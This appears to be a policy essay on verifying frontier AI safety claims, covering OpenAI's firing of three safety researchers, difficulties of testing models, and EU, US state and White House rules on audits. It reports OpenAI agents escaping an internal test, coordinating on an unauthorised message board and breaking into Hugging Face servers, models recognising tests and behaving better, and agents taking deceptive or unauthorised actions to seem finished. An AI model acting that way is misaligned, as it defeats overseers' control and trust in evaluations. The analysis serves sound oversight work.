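On 9 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out, but did not say what information was involved.

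Korbak said OpenAI had told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, but had given him no further details. He said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate after a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI. The three wrote in an open letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The letter also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

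The public evidence isn't enough to establish who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, because someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. OpenAI needs to control its secrets, and it would be less willing to let evaluators in if its staff could tell them anything. But evaluators depend on employees to explain documents and point out what is missing. The three researchers feared that the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If they are right, future interviews will be less informative, even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals.

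A written agreement between the company and the evaluator could reduce this problem by settling in advance what employees may discuss and who will rule on doubtful cases before anyone shares the information. Brundage and colleagues also want protected channels through which employees can tell auditors about problems. OpenAI did cooperate with METR on the Hugging Face investigation itself. It first planned a two-day site visit, then twice invited the investigators back because the data they had received was too limited. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

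### Why a model is harder to check than a feed

Many safety claims about AI models concern what a model could do for a skilled or persistent user, so the result of a test depends on how hard the tester tries. Anthropic argued in its 2025 sabotage report that Claude Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR thought it plausible that the model could reliably do some hour-long software tasks with a much more expensive setup, such as one that ran it 1,000 times and took the most common answer. METR did not consider this a serious sabotage risk, but the example shows why a failed attempt is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

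A model can also answer the same question differently each time. Suppose it gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 10,000. A tester who runs 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of seeing no dangerous advice, while a service with ten million conversations a day would give it in about 1,000 of them.

Like feeds, AI models change often, but a company may also run many versions of a model at once. Customers, staff and business partners may each have a version with different tools, instructions or safety filters. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an auditor could correctly find the main product safe and miss a riskier version used elsewhere in the company. Even if the model stays the same, giving it access to a new tool can make earlier test results misleading.

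The riskiest version of a model may be one that the public can't use. Companies use new models internally for weeks or months before release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. Anthropic had its Mythos Preview model available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. A test at the time of release would come too late to prevent harm in those weeks. METR argues in its *Progress Report* (2026) that evaluators should assess the whole company at regular intervals instead of examining one model at its launch.

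Internal use also has few outside witnesses. When an agent misbehaves inside an AI company, the evidence may exist only in the company's logs. The Hugging Face hack was an exception because the agents attacked another organisation. By contrast, millions of people see a platform's feed, and some can donate their data or complain to a regulator. There are also few experienced evaluators. Researchers from Redwood worked with METR on both of its investigations at OpenAI, so the two groups might miss the same problems.

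Some models show signs of recognising when they are being tested. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect emissions tests, but a model might learn to recognise safety tests without anyone intending it, because test questions often look artificial. If the model then behaves better than usual, the company can report the result honestly and still mislead people. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats this awareness as one of the issues affecting its fixed tests.

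Evaluators can look in a model's chain of thought for signs that it recognises a test, but the model may not write down everything that influences its answer. METR found in early 2026 that the most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, but recognising a test may not be hard enough to require it. Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning, but METR doubted in its 2025 review that this held for simple thoughts such as noticing a test. Comparing test results with logs of ordinary use would provide better evidence, although evaluators would need the company's permission to see the logs.

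Agents can also cheat to get a good score. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or unauthorised actions to finish them or appear to have finished them. An evaluator therefore has to read records of how the agent worked as well as count the correct answers.

### Where a model is easier to check

AI models are easier to recheck than social media feeds because a developer can save an exact copy of a model. Nobody can rerun a TikTok feed from 2024, because the videos, the users and the algorithm have all changed. If an AI company keeps an old model and its settings, a second team can repeat a safety test years later. A cryptographic commitment could show that the company hadn't altered the copy.

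Outsiders can check a reported test result by rerunning the test, even though results vary by chance. Suppose a company reports that a model fails a safety test 2% of the time. If that figure is right, a second team that runs the same test 2,000 times should see about 40 failures, and usually between 28 and 52. If the team sees 80, either the company's figure is wrong or the two tests differed in a way the teams need to find.

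Evaluators can also change one thing at a time, for example by running the same questions with a safety filter on and then off to see how much the filter contributes. They don't need months of viewing history or anyone's private data, and they can run thousands of conversations at once. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can run these tests without the developer's permission. If the weights are secret, evaluators need the developer to keep the right version and give them access to it.

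A saved model is less useful for investigating an incident such as the Hugging Face hack. The agents coordinated for several days on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, so their behaviour depended partly on what they told each other. To reconstruct that behaviour, investigators need the messages and the records of each agent's actions as well as the model.

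## What do laws and commitments require of frontier AI companies?

METR could read Anthropic's internal data and test OpenAI's monitoring only because the companies allowed it. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to test AI models without a company's permission, and Illinois will require yearly audits of large AI developers from 2028. Most other rules require companies to publish more about themselves but don't require anyone to check it. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) distinguishes disclosure, which California and New York require, from independent verification, which Illinois adds. Some instruments fall between the two, providing for outside checks that a company can decline.

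| Instrument | Who it covers | Outside check | Start | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | The Commission can demand documents and evaluate models | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU code of practice | Companies that sign it | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | August 2025 | None of its own |
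| DSA | ChatGPT, as a search engine | Compulsory yearly audit, researcher access | By January 2027 | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | None required | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| California SB 813 | Auditors that want state recognition | Optional | Criteria due by January 2028 | Loss of recognition |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors that check compliance with state law | None required | January 2029 | Removal from the state register, referral for enforcement |
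| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | None required | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | Compulsory yearly audit of large developers | January 2027, audits from January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed | Promised external auditor | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | None |

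### The Commission's powers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. These companies must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of each model's training data. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses "systemic risk". Developers of models that pose this risk must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents.

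These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. A later amendment postponed the parts of the act on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese outlet Yicai.

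Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, puts the number of recipients at more than 30. Some requests concerned the safety of the most advanced models. Others concerned copyright and transparency, and went particularly to companies that had not published a training-data summary or had stayed out of voluntary talks with the office.

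A company can be fined as much for a false answer as for breaking the act's main duties. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* gives the maximum as 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Lying is therefore less attractive than under the DSA, where the fine for a false answer is much smaller than the fine for the breach it conceals. Suppose an honest answer would lead to the full 3% fine, and a lie would lead to two such fines if the Commission discovered it and none otherwise. Lying would then be cheaper on average only if the chance of discovery was below 50%, compared with about 86% in the same example under the DSA.

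Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, either when a company's documents aren't enough to show whether it complies or when the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The Commission has since adopted detailed rules on these evaluations, including how it selects experts. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* gives the date of their entry into force as 10 August 2026. The law firm CMS noted that the draft version also mentioned model weights and the infrastructure the model runs on. Such access would let an evaluator check whether the model it tested was the one customers get, since a company could otherwise supply a different one for testing.

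It is less clear whether the Commission can examine a model that nobody outside the company can use. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But the act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The Commission might argue that a model the company uses for everyday work is no longer in development. Until it does, nobody can be sure that its powers cover the internal models that worry evaluators most.

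The Commission has few people to evaluate AI models but strong powers to act against them. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), or about one for each company that received a letter. After the summer's incidents with AI agents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A developer that refuses access can therefore lose more than a fine. But the Commission first has to learn that something has gone wrong. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out about the Hugging Face hack from a company blog post.

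### What signatories of the code of practice accept

The AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to evaluate them, but not to involve outsiders. The code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and published in July 2025, goes further. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

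Signatories give the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk by the time they release the model. The report describes the risks they found and explains why they consider them acceptable. The public may see only a summary or, in some cases, nothing.

The code also requires independent external evaluators to test the model, in addition to the company's own tests, with two exceptions. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through a full assessment. It can also skip it if it looked early for qualified evaluators, for instance with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A company that skips the outside evaluation must justify this to the AI Office, and a company that uses outside evaluators must give the office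 any available reports from them.

After release, signatories must give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, to its chain of thought, and to the version with the fewest safety measures. Evaluators need that last version because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to fulfil it, and someone who sees only the public version can't easily tell refusal from inability. The required access goes well beyond black-box access to the ordinary product, but it doesn't include the weights or the company's internal records.

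Companies could use either exception to evade evaluation. The company judges whether a new model is as safe as an old one, which is close to the question the evaluator was supposed to answer. Experienced evaluators are scarce, so even a company that searches honestly might find none available. The AI Office can question a company's use of either exception, so the code's value depends largely on whether those 36 people have time to do so.

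### The public summary of training data

The training-data summary requires only disclosure. Under the Commission's template, a company describes the main datasets it used, says whether it trained on its users' data or on material generated by other AI models, and gives rough amounts of the text, image, audio and video it used. It must also list the top 10% of the domain names it scraped, by amount of content, though smaller companies can list fewer.

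A newspaper that finds its website on the list knows that the company used it, but it learns very little if the site is missing. If a developer scraped ten million domains, the list would include one million and omit nine million, mostly small sites whose owners have no other way to find out. The newspaper could search its own server logs, which the company doesn't control, for visits from the company's scraping software. But the logs wouldn't show whether the company got a copy from someone else's collection.

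The AI Office can check whether a company has published a summary and filled in the template. According to the act's preamble, the office should not go through the training data work by work to assess copyright. Checking a summary against the data itself would require inspecting the company's files or using a method like that of Choi and colleagues, which can't yet detect a few undisclosed documents among millions. Developers have some reason to keep the full list private, since their choice of data is among the things competitors would most like to copy.

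### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, which brought OpenAI under the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act (DSA). The Commission gave OpenAI four months from notification, or until January 2027, to meet the extra duties. OpenAI will have to assess and reduce systemic risks from the service, including risks to elections, children and mental health. It will also have to follow the DSA's rules on audits, researcher access and advertising libraries.

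The Commission designated ChatGPT under the DSA because it can search the web. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) gives the number of EU users of this function as 159.1 million, which is only part of ChatGPT's audience. Many conversations don't involve a web search, and it is unsettled whether the rules cover them. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and doesn't appear to have separated its functions in the decision. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for including chat, because the DSA requires a company to assess the "related systems" of its service as well as the service itself. OpenAI could reply that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messages.

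An auditor could test how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources, or whether OpenAI's published figures match its records. Companies have usually published their first DSA audits about a year and a half after designation, so OpenAI's may not appear until spring 2028. The audit may also be disappointing, since early DSA auditors tended to check whether a risk assessment existed rather than whether it was right.

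Vetted researchers may learn more than the public can. Anyone can ask ChatGPT a thousand questions about an election and record which websites it cites, but this doesn't show what real voters asked or what answers they got. A vetted researcher could request those records, or totals drawn from them. Chatbot conversations can be even more revealing than viewing histories, so most of this research would belong in a secure environment. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch has probably applied for vetted access to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that the group is already using such access, but authorities had not yet approved any application.

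The separate right to public data will probably yield less from ChatGPT than from a social network such as X, where posts are visible to everyone, because ChatGPT writes each answer for one person.

Platform law also does not cover most of what distinguishes a frontier developer from a platform. The DSA applies to services that the public uses, so an auditor has no reason under it to examine an unreleased model or the agents that OpenAI's staff use to write code. An audit of ChatGPT's search function, however thorough, would not have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they had escaped from an internal test.

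### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first US state law on the safety of frontier AI. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and places its main duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state to what extent outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. The larger developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which EU platform law does not cover.

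*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes the approach of California's law as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while the government verifies their claims. So far the law relies much more on trust than on verification. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. But it doesn't require an independent check of the evidence behind those statements, and the report concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

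New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Sources disagree about its scope. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, write that it applies only to models that cost more than $100 million in computing and defines a catastrophe as harm to 100 people, compared with 50 in California's law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the amended act uses much the same definitions and thresholds as California's. The figures in the first account match the version New York's legislature passed in 2025, before the amendments, so the second account is probably current.

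All three states require companies to report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Outsiders could compare these reports with a company's safety claims, but the definitions of a serious incident are narrow. In the Illinois text, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring counts only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers without injuring anyone, and lawyers could disagree about whether such an event qualifies.

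### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first US state to require developers to undergo a yearly independent audit, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes. The audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Illinois uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as California.

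The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to all "reasonably necessary" materials, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. But the company can make the auditor read documents on its premises and can forbid notes and copies. Those limits protect secrets that hackers and rival developers want. They also make it hard for the auditor to show later what evidence supported the opinion, and the PCAOB judges financial audits on such evidence.

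The company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the company can hire a different auditor the next year, so the auditor still has the incentive to be lenient that was removed in Gujarat.

The auditor mostly checks the company against its own plan. The law requires a developer to write and follow a safety framework. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", but doesn't have to test any models. A developer that sets itself easy tasks could pass, much as Facebook passed privacy assessments based on controls that Facebook had described.

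The requirement that the auditor assess compliance with all of Section 10 of the act could make the audit considerably stronger, because that section includes the state's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A thorough auditor would verify what the company told the public about a model's dangers by comparing it with internal test results. A more cautious auditor might check only that somebody at the company approves such statements before they go out. The ban also exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, so an auditor could find that a claim was wrong without finding a violation. Incident reporting is in a different section, so the compulsory audit doesn't cover whether the company reported every incident it should have.

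Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. As far as it safely can, it must explain what kinds of material it redacted and why. The state also receives the redacted copy. The company must keep the full report while the model is in use and for five years afterward, which would help an investigator who already suspected something.

### California's rules for auditors

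On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about third-party AI auditors. Neither law requires an AI company to have an audit, although *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) refers to the state's "new audit requirements".

The first, SB 813, tells a state agency to decide by 1 January 2028 what an auditor must show to become a recognised "independent verification organization". The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that no developer has to hire one, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary. A developer might still want an audit for protection in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI model, a passed audit to a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though it doesn't decide the case. This may also tempt less careful companies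 to buy the narrowest audit that would impress a jury.

AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out the audits it covers. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), they may not seek a job with the company during the audit or take on work where a financial or business tie would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Anyone can report an auditor for misconduct, and the state can remove offenders. Poor work may be harder to catch than misconduct, because the law doesn't appear to provide for anyone to repeat a sample of the audits.

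Illinois audits begin on the day California's criteria are due and a year before California's register opens, so the first compulsory audits of frontier developers may come from firms that no state has examined. Virginia might add its own licensing system. Its legislators will probably consider one in early 2027, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by the Transparency Coalition, which campaigned for the new laws.

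### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia signed, and Elon Musk signed for xAI, which the White House now lists under SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that companies promise. They will monitor their models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an outside auditor or evaluator assess it, and have independent board members oversee everyone else. These commitments are broader than the laws in one respect, because they cover models during training as well as after release and include whether the models break into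 other systems in unintended ways.

The original accord had no dates. In early December the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would have an internal safety team and an external auditor, and would announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards should be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have the board committee meet by then. As Stan points out, there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet its December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor.

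Outsiders will be able to check whether each company names an auditor. They may not be able to check much else, because the reported terms don't specify what the auditor may see or whether anyone will publish the findings. The accord is also unlikely to replace the Illinois audit. Illinois will accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard only if that standard requires independent audits, and the accord creates no legal requirement. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

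### Objections to the new rules

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier version of AB 1405 because there are no agreed standards for auditing AI. Its representative, Laura Bennett, told legislators that a register of AI auditors without clear standards would lead to inconsistent audits and "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition replied that business depends on audited accounts and that registered auditors could create similar confidence in AI. But AI auditors have no equivalent of accounting rules, so his comparison doesn't answer the Chamber's objection. Legislators partly addressed it by delaying the register from 2027 to 2029 and having the state develop criteria first.

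The objection is stronger against Illinois, which requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" in a field that has hardly any. But an auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it described, or whether it published all the results, without an agreed measure of safety. Illinois could start with such claims and leave the harder judgements until the methods improve.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, argues that regulation should begin with compulsory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a reasonable argument for SB 53, because a published framework turns vague assurances into claims specific enough to check. But a company can describe a practice in detail and not follow it, so the argument is weaker as a reason for requiring only transparency.

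Cost is a weaker objection for the companies that the Illinois law covers. A company that barely qualifies, with $500 million in revenue, would pay about 0.1% of its annual revenue for a level 1 audit and 0.2% or more for level 2, by Brundage and colleagues' estimates. Staff time and security would add to the cost, and a developer might face separate audits under the DSA, the Illinois law and the accord. SB 813 requires California's agency to accept work done for similar rules where practicable, which would reduce duplication if the earlier auditor had examined the same claims.

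Rules like these can also protect dominant companies, because a large firm can spread the expense over more sales. The revenue threshold removes much of this advantage by exempting smaller developers from the audit. But a well-funded start-up could also avoid the audit by training a very powerful model before it earns $500 million. The AI Act's extra duties depend on the model rather than revenue, so they can cover such a start-up, but they also put more of the burden on newcomers.

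The market for auditors may need more protection from incumbents. AB 1405 exempts licensed accountants who meet certain conditions from some of its reporting and independence rules, presumably because their own profession already regulates them, but small research groups get no such exemption. SB 813 also requires engineers from competing AI companies to sit on the groups that advise on standards. These engineers know the technology best, but their employers will be subject to the resulting standards. Independent evaluators and AI safety experts will need enough seats to outweigh them.

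The last common complaint is that the penalties are too small or don't exist. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine under the AI Act would be $600 million, while Illinois could seek $3 million per repeat violation. The first Illinois fine for skipping an audit can't exceed $1 million, which may be less than a thorough audit costs. A large company would probably fear the publicity more than the fine. State laws also may not last. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois acted despite strong opposition from the Trump administration, and Newsom has asked for national rules.

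The accord has no penalties, but breaking it could still have legal consequences. If a company falsely tells customers that an independent auditor has found its controls effective, the FTC can treat the statement as deceptive, even if no law required the audit. It would be much harder to take legal action against a company that stops the promised work and makes no claims about it.
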